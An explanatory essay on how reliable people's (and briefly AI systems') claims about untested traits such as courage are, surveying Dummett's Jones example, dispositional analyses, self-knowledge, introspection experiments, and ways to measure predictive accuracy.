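# How reliable are people's and AI systems' claims about their own courage and other untested traits?

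## What does it mean to call someone brave who has never faced danger?

People call themselves brave, honest or loyal long before anything has tested those qualities, and they say the same about friends, recruits and job candidates. AI language models make similar claims about themselves when users ask. Experiments can show how often such claims come true, but the experimenter needs something to check. With an untested trait, it is not obvious what that would be, because nothing the person has done so far seems to make the claim true or false.

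Philosophers know this problem from an example in Michael Dummett's *Truth* (1959), an essay on whether every meaningful statement must be either true or false. A man named Jones has died without ever meeting danger. One acquaintance says he was brave and another says he was not, though they may agree about everything he ever did. They seem to disagree about whether he would have acted bravely if he had met danger. Dummett asked whether one of them has to be right.

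### Dispositions and conditionals

Bravery looks like a disposition, a property of behaving in a certain way if certain conditions arise. Glass breaks if something strikes it, and a glass that always stays in a cupboard is as fragile as one that fell on the floor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing an object actually does ever seems necessary for it to have its dispositions, which makes them puzzling compared with properties such as size and shape. A disposition's test conditions are the circumstances in which it would show itself. For courage, these are danger, or a serious loss that arouses fear.

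The obvious way to explain a disposition is to say what would happen in the test conditions. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) states this "simple conditional analysis" in general form before criticizing it: something x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if, were x to undergo s at t, x would give r. On this analysis, Jones was brave if and only if he would have acted well in danger. This improves on Rudolf Carnap's proposal of the 1930s, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if someone puts a thing into water, the thing is soluble if and only if it dissolves. Carnap accepted that his rule leaves open whether a lump of sugar that stays dry is soluble. It would also leave open whether Jones was brave, because he never faced danger.

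The simple analysis closes the gap but gets some cases wrong, as C. B. Martin showed with a device he called an electro-fink. Call a wire live if it is disposed to conduct when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink is attached to a dead wire, senses when a conductor is approaching, and makes the wire live at the moment of contact. The wire would therefore conduct if touched, even though it is now dead. A reversed device cuts the current in a live wire at contact, so the wire would fail the test even though it is now live. Lewis remarks that the reversed device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker, and he calls a disposition that would vanish as soon as someone tested it "finkish". Padding around a glass interferes differently, because the glass stays fragile and the padding only prevents it from breaking.

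Similar cases can arise with people. A timid recruit might become brave in the first minutes of shelling because the men beside him need him. He would pass the test, but it would be odd to say he was brave before the shelling began. A steady person might set off towards a burning car and lose her steadiness halfway there, at the first explosion. A brave person might be sedated when a fire starts and unable to act.

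Some philosophers still defend the simple analysis. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that the padded glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its padding. Similarly, they say that the supposedly dead wire attached to the electro-fink is live. Lewis had earlier taken much the same view of padding but not of finkish cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension between his two positions. In his finkish example, a sorcerer who likes one glass from a production line has resolved to cast a spell that would instantly change it if anything ever struck it, so that it would survive the blow. Until then he does nothing to the glass, and it remains an exact physical duplicate of the others on the line. Lewis finds it far more plausible that duplicates have the same dispositions than that the sorcerer's intentions have already made one of them sturdy.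 By the same reasoning, Jones and an exact double of Jones would be equally brave even if somebody stood behind the double with a syringe.

The recruit is a harder case than the glass, because what changes him under fire is partly his own make-up. A man who reliably becomes brave when others need him may already be a brave man who is slow to start. Philosophers disagree about whether something's own make-up can interfere with its dispositions in this way, and ordinary usage does not settle the question. A commander can predict what the recruit will do without settling it, but a biographer describing his character needs to know whether he was brave all along. The recruit's conduct under fire is direct evidence of how he responds to danger, but only indirect evidence of whether he was brave beforehand.

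### Is there a fact about Jones?

Lewis repairs the conditional analysis by starting from the idea that a disposition has a causal basis, a property of the thing that would join with the stimulus to produce the response. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, an object is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause it to do M. For Jones, B would be some combination of nerves, habits and convictions. He either had B on the day he died or did not, so facts about him at the time settled whether he was brave, even though no danger ever revealed them.

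This is also what most people would say on first hearing the story. *A guide to reading "The Reality of the Past"*, a university handout on a different essay of Dummett's, describes the common view that brave behaviour results from being brave and is the best evidence of it. On this view, we could not find out whether someone who never faced danger was brave, but there must still be a fact of the matter. The handout contrasts this with the view of a behaviourist who thinks that "brave" means only reacting bravely when in danger. For her, it was neither true nor false that Jones was brave.

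Dummett reached a similar conclusion without relying on behaviourism. Suppose we knew everything that normally counts for or against the claim that Jones would have acted bravely in danger, such as how he bore illness, what his friends expected of him, and how he took a scolding. We might still have no grounds for saying whether he would have. Anyone who insists that he either would or would not have acted bravely must suppose that the answer depends on an undiscovered ordinary fact, as if character were a hidden mechanism, or on an extraordinary fact that perhaps only God could know. Dummett thought we should be ready to say that there may be no fact about how Jones would have acted.

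The hidden mechanism is less of a problem than he suggested. Jones's bravery could have had a physical basis in his brain, as a glass's fragility does in its molecular structure. But the state of his brain need not have settled whether he was brave, because "danger" covers many kinds of situation. Even "fragile" has this trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear whether twisting and shaking count as tests of fragility alongside striking, or whether a house of cards that collapses has shown the same property as a glass that shatters. Jones might have gone into a burning house for a child and run from a dog. It could be plainly true or false that he would have done each of these things, without that settling whether he was brave.

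Bravery also comes in degrees, which a plain conditional does not capture. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raise this objection to all conditional analyses of dispositions, since one glass can be more fragile than another. In their own account, from 2008, a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the possible test cases. Applied to Jones, this makes bravery roughly the share of possible dangers in which he would have acted well. If the share was close to all or close to none, a fact about Jones made one acquaintance right. If it was near the middle, a complete description of his brain would give us the share, and the only question left would be how we choose to use the word "brave". Even a conditional about one specific situation can be indefinite, if his conduct would have depended on how he had slept or who was watching. Dummett's doubt therefore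 still applies if Jones was near the middle, as many people may be.

### Courage, fearlessness and recklessness

So far "acting well" has served as a rough definition of courage. More precisely, courage is acting for a worthwhile end despite fear or risk. Fearlessness is only the absence of fear, which may come from temperament, drink or ignorance of the danger. A roofer who feels no fear at a height may need no courage to climb a ladder, whereas a person terrified of heights may need a great deal. Recklessness is a separate failing, in which a person takes a risk without weighing it. Webber (2015), in *Character, Attitude and Disposition*, describes it as the lack of a general concern to take the details of a situation into account.

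An onlooker cannot always tell whether someone is brave. A man who runs into a burning building may be brave, or may not have noticed how bad the fire is, and one who stays outside may have judged correctly that the building is empty. By the definition, "I wouldn't be scared" is a prediction of fearlessness rather than a claim to courage, and someone who makes it could turn out to be scared and still act superbly. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, thought that rash people wish for dangers beforehand but draw back once they are in them, while brave people are quiet beforehand and keen in the action. If he was right, loudly claiming courage in advance would be mild evidence of lacking it, though he offered observation rather than data.

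### Are character traits like fragility?

Treating courage as similar to fragility assumes that a person can have it without ever showing it. Maria Alvarez questions the comparison in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?* (2017). She compares how character traits and standard physical dispositions show themselves, what triggers them and what underlies them, and finds important differences. She also asks whether a person can have a trait without ever having shown it, which bears directly on Jones.

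For many traits the answer looks like no. Someone who has had money and needy neighbours for forty years and has given nothing away is not generous. But that person had forty years of chances to give, whereas Jones had no chance to show courage, so his blank record is not evidence of cowardice. It is still doubtful whether he had the trait at all or only the makings of it. "He might well have turned out brave" seems a more natural description of Jones than "he was brave".

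Webber's account suggests what the makings are. He thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on traits that are reactions to a particular trigger. Adventurous people, by contrast, look for novelty in whatever situation they are in, and timid people look for familiarity. Webber explains such traits by what psychologists call attitudes, which are clusters of thoughts and feelings that together evaluate something, such as coffee, democracy or other people's happiness. An attitude's content is the evaluation, and its strength depends on how firmly its parts are linked. The stronger it is, the more situations it affects. On the view of dispositions Webber prefers here, a trait is always at work, rather than waiting for a trigger, and produces its result whenever nothing stronger opposes it.

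Webber doesn't use courage as an example, but the account extends to it easily enough. Jones presumably had attitudes towards his own safety, strangers in trouble, keeping his word and looking foolish. These would have shown in whether he contradicted his employer and how he behaved when a friend was in disgrace. If courage draws on such attitudes, there were already facts about Jones that bore on whether he was brave, and his acquaintances could have collected some evidence without seeing him in danger.

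On this account, the evidence is weaker than that suggests, for two reasons. The first is that attitudes grow stronger with use. Webber illustrates this with an experiment by Danny Axsom and Joel Cooper (1985), in which people hoping to lose weight attended five sessions over three weeks. Some did hard, boring mental tasks, some did easy ones and some did none. Six months later the hard-task group were on average eight pounds lighter than at the start, while the others had not changed beyond chance variation, and the difference held after another six months. The explanation is that people who had to keep reminding themselves why they put up with the tedium strengthened their attitude in favour of losing weight. This is one study of dieting, and the reminding is inferred from the result. But if the mechanism is general, a resolve to stand firm that has never had to overcome anything is likely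 to be weak, however sincere. The second reason is that the content of such a resolve is likely to be thin. Webber quotes Aristotle's remark that people who have just learned something can string the words together without yet knowing it.

The other difficulty is that an attitude's influence can vary from day to day, whatever its usual strength. It depends on what Webber calls accessibility, meaning how readily the attitude comes into play, which the surroundings can temporarily increase. A silent crowd may make the fear of looking foolish more accessible just when concern for a stranger ought to prevail. So even a complete list of Jones's attitudes would not be enough to predict what he would do in a particular danger without a description of that danger. Webber takes all this as support for the reality of character, while his opponents doubt that people have traits broad enough to deserve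 names like "brave".

### "I am brave" and "I would climb down"

People and AI systems make different kinds of claims about their own traits. A self-ascription is a statement that one has a trait, such as "I am brave". A self-prediction is a statement of what one would do in a described situation, such as "If a stranger fell onto the tracks and no train was in sight, I would climb down and help." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction for objects, between words like "fragile", which don't state the test or the response, and descriptions such as "disposed to break in response to being struck".

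"I am brave" is harder to prove wrong than the prediction about the tracks. It doesn't specify which dangers count, what response they call for or how often the speaker must respond that way. Two people can sincerely say it and mean quite different things, and someone who fails to help once can usually interpret the claim in a way that fits the failure. The prediction specifies the circumstances and the act, so a single incident could refute it.

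Saying that one is brave still doesn't mean the same thing as predicting what one would do in danger. The prediction might come true because the speaker cannot bear to look timid in front of her colleagues, or because she doesn't realize how far she could fall. A brave speaker might also fail to do what she predicted because she has sprained her ankle. A run of accurate predictions across varied dangers would support her claim to be brave, but someone would still have to judge whether her ends were worthwhile and whether she had fear or risk to overcome. That judgement is even harder with a language model, since nobody has established that such a system has anything like fear. People can still check what it would do in a described situation.

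Other people can say of a woman "she is brave", which is a third-party ascription, or make the matching prediction, "she would climb down". But when she says "I would climb down" herself, she may be deciding to do it as she speaks, and no onlooker can make that decision for her.

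## Does a person have special access to what she would do?

We usually take people's word about their own minds. If a patient says her knee hurts, or a friend says he expects rain and means to leave at six, it would be odd to ask for evidence. A woman who says "I would climb down" is also talking about herself. Whether we should trust her in the same way depends on why we trust people about their pains, beliefs and intentions.

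### Pains, beliefs and intentions

Our access to our own minds seems special in two ways, which the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2025) calls "privileged" and "peculiar". Access is privileged if a person's beliefs about her own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about everyday objects or other minds. It is peculiar if she gets it by a method that others cannot use in the same way. A peculiar method need not be reliable. For example, only the dreamer can report a dream from memory, but she may still get it badly wrong. So even if a person has a private way of judging what she would do in danger, her judgement may be no more reliable than that of someone who has watched her for years.

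Most philosophers accept that we have both kinds of access to at least some of our mental states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003). Few of them now think that anyone is infallible about all of her own states. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him because she trusts him, but he is mistaken, so she is wrong about her own attitude.

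The reasons to trust what a person says about her own mind depend on the kind of mental state. Many philosophers think that a sensation such as pain is exactly as it seems to the person who has it, which leaves little room for error. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that someone who wants to know whether he believes there will be a third world war looks at the same evidence he would use to judge whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency method, because he looks through the belief to what it is about. For intentions, Sarah Paul has proposed that a person who has decided to do something has good reason to believe that she intends to do it, since deciding is normally enough for intending.

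None of these explanations carries over to "I would stand firm". The statement is about what the speaker would do in circumstances that have not arisen, so she cannot find the answer in a present sensation. She can decide to stand firm and so know that she intends to, but people do not always do what they intend. Part of this difficulty affects ordinary attitudes too. Wanting lemonade is partly a disposition to go to the refrigerator if one thinks there is some in it, and Paul Boghossian asked in 1989 how anyone could observe such a disposition by looking inward. The difficulty is much greater for courage, because so much of the trait consists of what the person would do.

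Other people can check a claim about conduct without relying on the speaker's report, since they can see for themselves whether she climbed down. Claims about sensations are harder to check independently. As Alvin Goldman has pointed out, a brain scan can identify pain only because researchers have already matched scans with people's own reports of pain.

### Learning about one's character from evidence

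In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that people find out about themselves in much the same way as they find out about others. He thought that any difference was one of degree, and that it arose because each of us is always there to observe our own behaviour. He extended this to silent thought, suggesting that we eavesdrop on what we say to ourselves much as we overhear what other people say aloud, although nobody else can hear the silent part.

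On Ryle's view, Jones, who died without ever meeting danger, had more evidence about his character than either of the acquaintances who argued over it. He was present every time he kept an objection to himself or admitted a mistake, and they saw only some of those occasions. But like everyone else, he lacked the crucial observation of how he acted in danger, so his advantage over a wife or an old friend might have been small.

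Quassim Cassam thinks this leaves out much of the speaker's evidence. In his draft chapter *Knowing Yourself*, he calls people's knowledge of their own characters, values and emotions "substantial" self-knowledge, in contrast to trivial cases such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort, is easy to get wrong and often runs into obstacles such as self-deception. It needs evidence, but Cassam denies that the evidence has to be behaviour.

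Cassam's example is Woody, a fastidious man. Woody feels dismay and irritation when he pictures his teenagers' bedrooms, and when he remembers leaving his desk untidy yesterday, he wants to put it right as soon as possible. From such feelings and thoughts, which Cassam calls internal promptings, Woody can infer that he cares about tidiness and detail. He needs a further inference to conclude that he is fastidious, because he may wonder whether he cares enough to deserve the word, or whether he has obsessive compulsive disorder instead. His friends can go only on what he says and does, so he has evidence that they lack unless he tells them about it. But he has to interpret that evidence, and he can get it wrong.

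The case for trusting people about untested courage is weaker than the case for trusting Woody. He comes across untidiness every day, so his irritation is a response to exactly what fastidious people mind. Somebody who has never been in danger can notice how much she cares about other people, or how ashamed she feels after backing down in an argument, but she has to imagine anything closer to danger.

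There is some evidence that imagination helps. Krista Lawlor describes a woman, Katherine, who is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" start running through her head. To find out whether this is a real wish or an idle thought, Katherine imagines holding a newborn baby, notices that it makes her happy and concludes that she wants another child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with a 1999 study by Oliver Schultheiss and Joachim Brunstein, which suggests that people can discover their unconscious motives if they picture a future event in detail and notice what feelings it brings up. If so, a speaker should learn more by imagining the situation carefully than by answering quickly. But this can only help if the imagined feeling resembles the real one, and it is hard to summon strong fear while sitting somewhere safe.

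Cassam's discussion of Proust gives an example of how this can fail. Marcel, the narrator of *Remembrance of Things Past*, examines his feelings and concludes that he no longer loves Albertine and would be glad to part from her. Then he hears that she has gone, and feels an anguish he doesn't think he can bear for long. Cassam reads this as Marcel discovering that he had loved her all along, which he could now infer from his suffering. Because Marcel is fictional, the example isn't evidence of how common such mistakes are. But he had all the inner evidence anyone could have had beforehand and believed he had left nothing out, and the most important evidence came only when he heard that she had gone.

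### Experiments on introspection

If inner evidence is the speaker's main advantage, it matters how well people read it. In the best-known challenge to the idea that they read it well, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own judgements and choices. They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes that lead from a stimulus to their response. People are sometimes unaware of a stimulus that influenced them, or aware of the stimulus but not of its influence.

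In one experiment, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, found a similar problem in judgements of people. They filmed two interviews with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Viewers of the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while viewers of the cold one found them irritating. The viewers did not realize that their overall impression of him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold interview tended to think instead that his irritating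 accent had made them dislike him.

An older experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter comes closer to courage, because it measured how much pain people would tolerate. The experimenters gave some subjects a dummy pill before the electric shocks and told them it would cause palpitations and trembling. According to *The Limits of Introspection*, a LessWrong post, these subjects tolerated shocks four times as strong as the controls did, but only three of twelve connected the pill with their tolerance. The usual explanation is that they blamed the pill, not the shocks, for their pounding hearts, and so felt less afraid. Someone predicting how much pain she could stand probably wouldn't consider what she would blame for her racing heart. However, as a commenter on the post pointed out, it is unclear from the summaries whether enough people noticed the pill's effect to account for the difference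 between the groups.

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that such results arise because people answer questions about their own motives from general theories about why people like or do things. People know that shoppers prefer well-made stockings, so a shopper says that her pair looked well made. An onlooker holds the same theories and could have given the same answer. If this is what usually happens, a person's account of her motives is no more reliable than an intelligent stranger's.

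Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and that several of the experiments relied on unsuitable statistical tests. In one of these experiments, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had asked subjects to judge a job applicant and say which facts about her had influenced them. The critics reanalysed the results and found clear evidence that the subjects had some access to their own reasoning.

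*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. This mistake is possible, since a shopper who says that one pair seemed softer may be accurately describing how it seemed to her. She is wrong about the cause only if she adds that the material made the difference, and it is not clear that people should expect introspection to reveal causes.

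Wilson accepted in 2002 that the argument he had made with Nisbett was wrong about responses that the conscious self produces, and that people do have privileged access to the causes of those responses. This access helps a person predict what she will do after a week's thought, such as whether she will report a colleague's fraud, but it helps less in predicting what she will do in the first seconds of a fire.

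People can also predict choices that they can't explain. A man who has ordered coffee after lunch a thousand times may know that he will order it again without having any idea why he likes it. His prediction is reliable as long as the causes he fails to notice stay the same. In an untested situation, they may change without his realizing that they ever mattered, so the stocking and shock experiments cast more doubt on claims about courage than on claims about habits.

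Choice-blindness experiments also test people's explanations, by asking them to explain a choice they did not make. In the first, published by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on three of the fifteen trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually gave reasons just as readily, and some cited features that only the face in their hand had, such as earrings. The same researchers repeated the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers noticed at most a third of the swaps.

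The stakes in these choices were very low. Someone who barely preferred one face to the other might accept the photograph in front of her, or might not want to accuse the experimenter of a mistake. Poor memory for an unfamiliar face would also produce some of the errors, and those would not be evidence about access to reasons. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2013 by repeating the face experiment and, for some choices, having an interviewer help participants describe carefully how they had decided. With this help, participants detected the swap about four times in five. The interview may only have helped them remember the chosen face, but the result suggests that people can learn more about their own choices, when they make an effort, than their quick explanations show.

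A fluent explanation is poor evidence for an untested claim. If people can give good reasons for a choice they never made, a person's ability to explain why she would stand firm does little to show that she would.

### Making up one's mind

So far the speaker has been treated by these accounts as a kind of witness to herself.

Richard Moran thinks this picture misses what is distinctive about speaking for oneself. If someone asks a juror whether she believes the defendant is guilty, she weighs the testimony and makes up her mind rather than looking for signs of the belief in herself. Her answer, "I believe he did it", commits her to the claim that he did it, and if she later votes to acquit, she has to explain herself. A journalist who predicted her vote would only have to correct the prediction.

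Moran contrasts this with learning about one's own attitude from evidence. If Kate's therapist had been right, she might have accepted on his authority that she distrusted her mother, while finding nothing untrustworthy in her mother when she thought about it. She would have known about the distrust without being able to endorse it. Moran also argues that the juror's method gives her knowledge. In his view, people could not reason at all without assuming that their reasons shape their attitudes, so they are entitled to that assumption and to the answers that depend on it.

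This method has limits even for beliefs. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that considering whether something is true may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. She concludes that the method does not give us knowledge of our dispositional beliefs, the ones we hold even when we are not thinking about them. The objection is more serious for claims about conduct. A nurse who asks herself whether she would report a surgeon's mistake may think about the patients, conclude that she ought to report it, and say "I would". She has found out what she now thinks is right, but not what she would do next month with the surgeon standing beside her. And the method cannot answer "Am I brave?" at all, because deciding that bravery is good does not make anyone brave.

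Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief helps explain why people don't always act as their words suggest. He holds that believing something consists in having many dispositions, including the disposition to say that one believes it. Sincerely saying so is therefore only part of believing it. A manager may sincerely say that all applicants deserve an equal hearing and still interrupt some of them more than others. Schwitzgebel thinks that what people say about their beliefs will usually match their other dispositions when the belief is morally and socially neutral, has a simple connection with behaviour, and shows itself mainly in what people assert. The belief that a shop shuts at six, for example, meets all three conditions.

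Courage meets none of these conditions. People admire it, it has no simple connection with any one kind of act, and it shows in danger far more than in talk. Schwitzgebel's account is about beliefs, but if something similar holds for traits, a woman who says she is brave has shown that she is disposed to say so, and her other dispositions may or may not match.

People can, however, work to close the gap between what they say and what they do. Victoria McGeer argues that when people ascribe an attitude to themselves, they commit themselves to behaving accordingly. They can be excellent predictors of their own behaviour because they can make the predictions come true. A man who tells his friends that he wants to go to the beach has given himself a reason to go when the chance comes. He has real authority about what he will do, but it depends on his controlling his actions, and he may lose that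 control in danger.

### When "I would stand firm" is a resolution

Berislav Marušić has made the best case for allowing the speaker to disagree with the evidence. His *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012) starts with someone who decides to give up smoking. She throws away her cigarettes, tells her friends she won't smoke any more and moves her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section. She knows that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they succeed, and has no reason to think she is different. Her doctor, who knows all this, should expect her to fail. But if the smoker agrees with the doctor, she cannot sincerely tell her friends she has stopped, and it is hard to see why she would change the booking.

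The difficulty comes from two principles that both look right. We should not believe something when the evidence makes it likely to be false, and a decision is serious only if the person believes she will carry it out. Marušić gives up the first principle for matters that are up to us. He argues that an observer should settle the question of what someone will do by predicting from the evidence, but that the person herself can settle it by deciding, and should then go by her reasons for acting. In *Evidence and Agency*, the book-length version of the argument, he concludes that someone can rationally believe she will do something important even though the evidence is against it.

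Marušić defines an action as up to us if and only if, in every relevant possible case in which we fail to do it, we fail because we stop trying. Giving up smoking meets the definition, since the only way to fail is to light another cigarette. Getting into Yale Law School does not, because an applicant can try as hard as possible and still lose out to better candidates. When an action is up to us, Marušić says, the belief that we will do it is meant to make itself true rather than to report a fact that is already settled, so he thinks it is a mistake to judge it like a forecast.

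Marušić applies this to a case of failed courage. In the Gospels, Christ tells Peter that Peter will deny him three times. Peter insists that he will not, but then he does. Although Peter could hardly have had better evidence about what he would do, Marušić thinks he was right to persist in his intention and to refuse to believe the prediction, because it was up to him whether to deny Christ and it mattered immensely that he should not.

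If Marušić is right, a woman who means "I would stand firm" as a resolution need not be foolish or insincere just because most people in her position give way. This is a substantial defence of her, but it concerns only what she may reasonably believe. An employer or commander who relies on her needs to know how likely she is to stand firm.

On that question Marušić sides with the observer. In his view, the doctor should think the smoker likely to fail, even if the doctor knows everything about the circumstances of the decision, although someone who trusts the smoker may share the smoker's belief. In *Agency and Evidence*, he goes further and accepts that even fully rational people will sometimes not know what they will do, because evidence of a real chance that they won't follow through prevents their belief from being knowledge. A resolution can therefore justify the speaker's confidence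 without giving her privileged access to what she will do.

The resolution also has to last through the test itself. Under Marušić's definition, an action remains up to a person even if she is very likely to stop trying, which is what people do when their courage fails. A soldier who runs away could have stayed, and that may be a good reason to hold him responsible, but not to have expected him to stay. Fainting under threat doesn't fit the definition because a person who faints has not stopped trying, and the same may be true of freezing, so even the speaker has to rely on evidence to predict whether she would faint or freeze.

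A person who ignores the chance of failure may also fail to guard against it. A gambler who thinks he will probably relapse can ask the casino to ban him. One who thinks only that giving up will be hard may rely on willpower instead and keep visiting his friends at the tables. Marušić allows that people sometimes need to look at themselves as an observer would to take such precautions. Similarly, a nurse who resolves to report mistakes would do well to ask what usually stops nurses from doing so, and to arrange for a colleague to come with her.

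Many "I would" statements are not resolutions. Someone who says over dinner that she would have hidden refugees during a war has not decided anything, because she has nothing to decide. A person who has resolved to act in some future danger can often act on that resolution now, for example by taking a rescue course or telling people who will hold her to it. Marušić mentions a story that Charles de Gaulle announced on television that he was giving up smoking, which would have made it embarrassing to start again. When the speaker has done nothing of this kind, it is reasonable to treat her statement as a forecast and ask how good her evidence is.

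A real resolution still gives other people some evidence of what a person would do. Those who resolve to stand firm may well do so more often than those who have never thought about it, partly because the resolution itself affects what they do. The smoking figures take this into account because they describe people who had already decided to stop. To judge how reliable a resolution to stand firm is, an observer would similarly need to find people who had made one before they met the danger and count how many kept it.

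## How is the accuracy of such a claim measured, and how high could it be?

Suppose 100 passengers say whether they would intervene if a man began threatening a stranger on their train, and each later faces exactly that situation. Eighty say they would intervene. In the event, 30 of the 100 do, including 28 of the 80 who said they would.

| | Intervened | Did not intervene | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
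| Said yes | 28 | 52 | 80 |
| Said no | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Whether these passengers know themselves depends on what we want from their predictions.

### Level error and ordering accuracy

As a group, the passengers were much too optimistic, predicting a rate of 80% when the actual rate was 30%. The level error is the difference between the predicted and actual rates of an act, here 50 percentage points.

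Their answers were still some guide to who would act. Of those who said yes, 35% intervened, against 10% of those who said no. Ordering accuracy is how well predictions separate the people who will act from those who won't, and researchers usually give it as a correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone who said yes acted and nobody else did, while 0 would mean that the answers were no help in telling people apart. To get the correlation for a table like this one, multiply the two cells in which prediction and conduct agree, subtract the product of the two in which they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

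$$\frac{28 \times 18 - 52 \times 2}{\sqrt{80 \times 20 \times 30 \times 70}} = \frac{400}{1833} \approx 0.22$$

An outsider who has met none of the passengers might know the base rate, which is the share of comparable people who intervene in such situations. If it is 30%, she gives every passenger a 30% chance. Her estimates have no level error, but they also have no ordering accuracy because they are the same for everybody. She could predict how many passengers will step in, which the passengers themselves would get badly wrong. But she could only guess which of two passengers is more likely to do so, and the passengers' own answers would be a little better than guessing.

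Someone who has to predict what each passenger will do needs a measure that combines both kinds of accuracy. A common one is the average squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person acted, 0 if not), averaged over everyone. Lower is better. If "yes" counts as 100% and "no" as 0%, the passengers score 0.54, because 54 of the 100 were wrong. The outsider scores 0.21. If the outsider also hears each passenger's answer, and has learned from earlier cases to treat a yes as 35% and a no as 10%, her score improves only to 0.20. Counting "yes" as 100% is a bit harsh on the passengers, who may have meant only "probably", but even "probably" would have been wrong for most of those who said yes.

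A group can forecast exactly how many of its members will act even when the members' own predictions are poor. If 30 of 100 passengers say they would intervene and 30 different passengers do, the group's forecast is exactly right, but everyone who said yes was wrong, and the correlation between answers and actions is −0.43. When the answers are yes or no, though, a gap between the number who say yes and the number who act limits how high the correlation can be. If 80 say yes and 30 act, it can't exceed 0.33, even if all 30 had said yes beforehand. So when nearly everyone claims to be brave, the claim is bound to be a poor way to identify those who are.

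### Who predicts and who acts

It is hard to follow the same people from a prediction to a danger, so many experimenters compare two groups. Forecasters predict what they would do in a described situation, and experiencers, a comparable group ideally formed by random assignment, face the real situation. The difference between the predicted and actual rates is the level error. With 100 people in each group and rates of 80% and 30%, the 50-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so chance could not plausibly account for it.

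This design has the advantage that nobody predicts before acting, so the prediction can't influence the act. If McGeer is right that people try to live up to what they have said about themselves, someone who has just told an experimenter that she would intervene may intervene for that reason. The philosopher Mark Alfano argues that attributing virtues to people is similarly self-fulfilling, since adults become more generous when told they are generous. Also, a participant who predicted her reaction to a staged threat a week earlier would probably recognise it when the actors turned up.

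However, the design can't show who was right about herself, because no one in it both predicts and acts. In the train example, suppose the researcher knew only that 80 of 100 forecasters said yes and 30 of 100 experiencers acted. She could conclude that at least 50 of the 80 who said yes would have been wrong if they had faced the same test, but not which ones. The correlation between prediction and conduct could be anywhere from 0.33 down to −0.76, the value if all 20 people who said no would have intervened. A forecaster who learns of the result has good reason to be less confident, but her prediction may still have been right.

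To measure ordering accuracy, researchers need a prediction and an outcome from each person. These are easy to collect for an exam or a job, which most people will face anyway, but much harder for behavior in a fire.

### How well people rate their own abilities

The broadest summary of studies comparing people's self-ratings with their own results is about ability. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared self-rated ability with test scores, grades or the judgements of teachers and supervisors. The average correlation was 0.29. If self-ratings and performance both follow bell curves, a person who rates herself in the top half is there about 59% of the time.

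All 22 correlations were positive, but they ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. The highest was for language competence. Learners constantly find out whether they have used the right word, and it is hard to interpret a wrong one flatteringly. The lowest was for nonverbal skills, such as judging from someone's manner whether they are lying, where people seldom learn the truth afterwards.

Other comparisons fit the same explanation, but with weaker evidence. Self-ratings correlated with performance at 0.28 when they were about a specific task and at 0.18 when they were more general. The correlation was 0.32 for familiar tasks and 0.26 for unfamiliar ones, and 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for complex ones. The figures for familiarity and complexity come from only two meta-analyses each, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether any of these differences was statistically significant. More surprisingly,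 self-ratings made after a test were hardly more accurate than those made before it (0.29 against 0.27). This may be because people with a low opinion of themselves find a test harder than others who perform equally well, so taking it confirms their opinion. If that also happens with danger, a frightened person who behaved well may still believe afterward that she is a coward.

On this evidence, people seem likely to judge their own courage poorly, because most get little feedback about it, serious danger is unfamiliar and complicated, and people care about being brave. But Zell and Krizan excluded studies of personality, so their 0.29 describes skills such as algebra and typing. Applying it to courage, which has no equivalent of an exam mark, would be a guess.

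Part of the shortfall may also come from the exam mark, because a single test is an imperfect measure of ability. Even someone who knew her ability exactly would not predict her score exactly. Ten of the meta-analyses gave results both with and without a statistical correction for measurement error, and the correction raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.35.

David Dunning and Erik Helzer called the synthesis comprehensive but incomplete in *Beyond the Correlation Coefficient in Studies of Self-Assessment Accuracy* (2014), a commentary in the same issue of the journal. They objected to relying on correlations as the measure of accuracy. For example, if every student in a class expects exactly 20 marks more than she gets on an exam, the correlation between expectation and result is a perfect 1, although every student is wrong. Zell and Krizan acknowledge in their appendix that a correlation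 cannot show whether people rate themselves too high or too low, or by how much.

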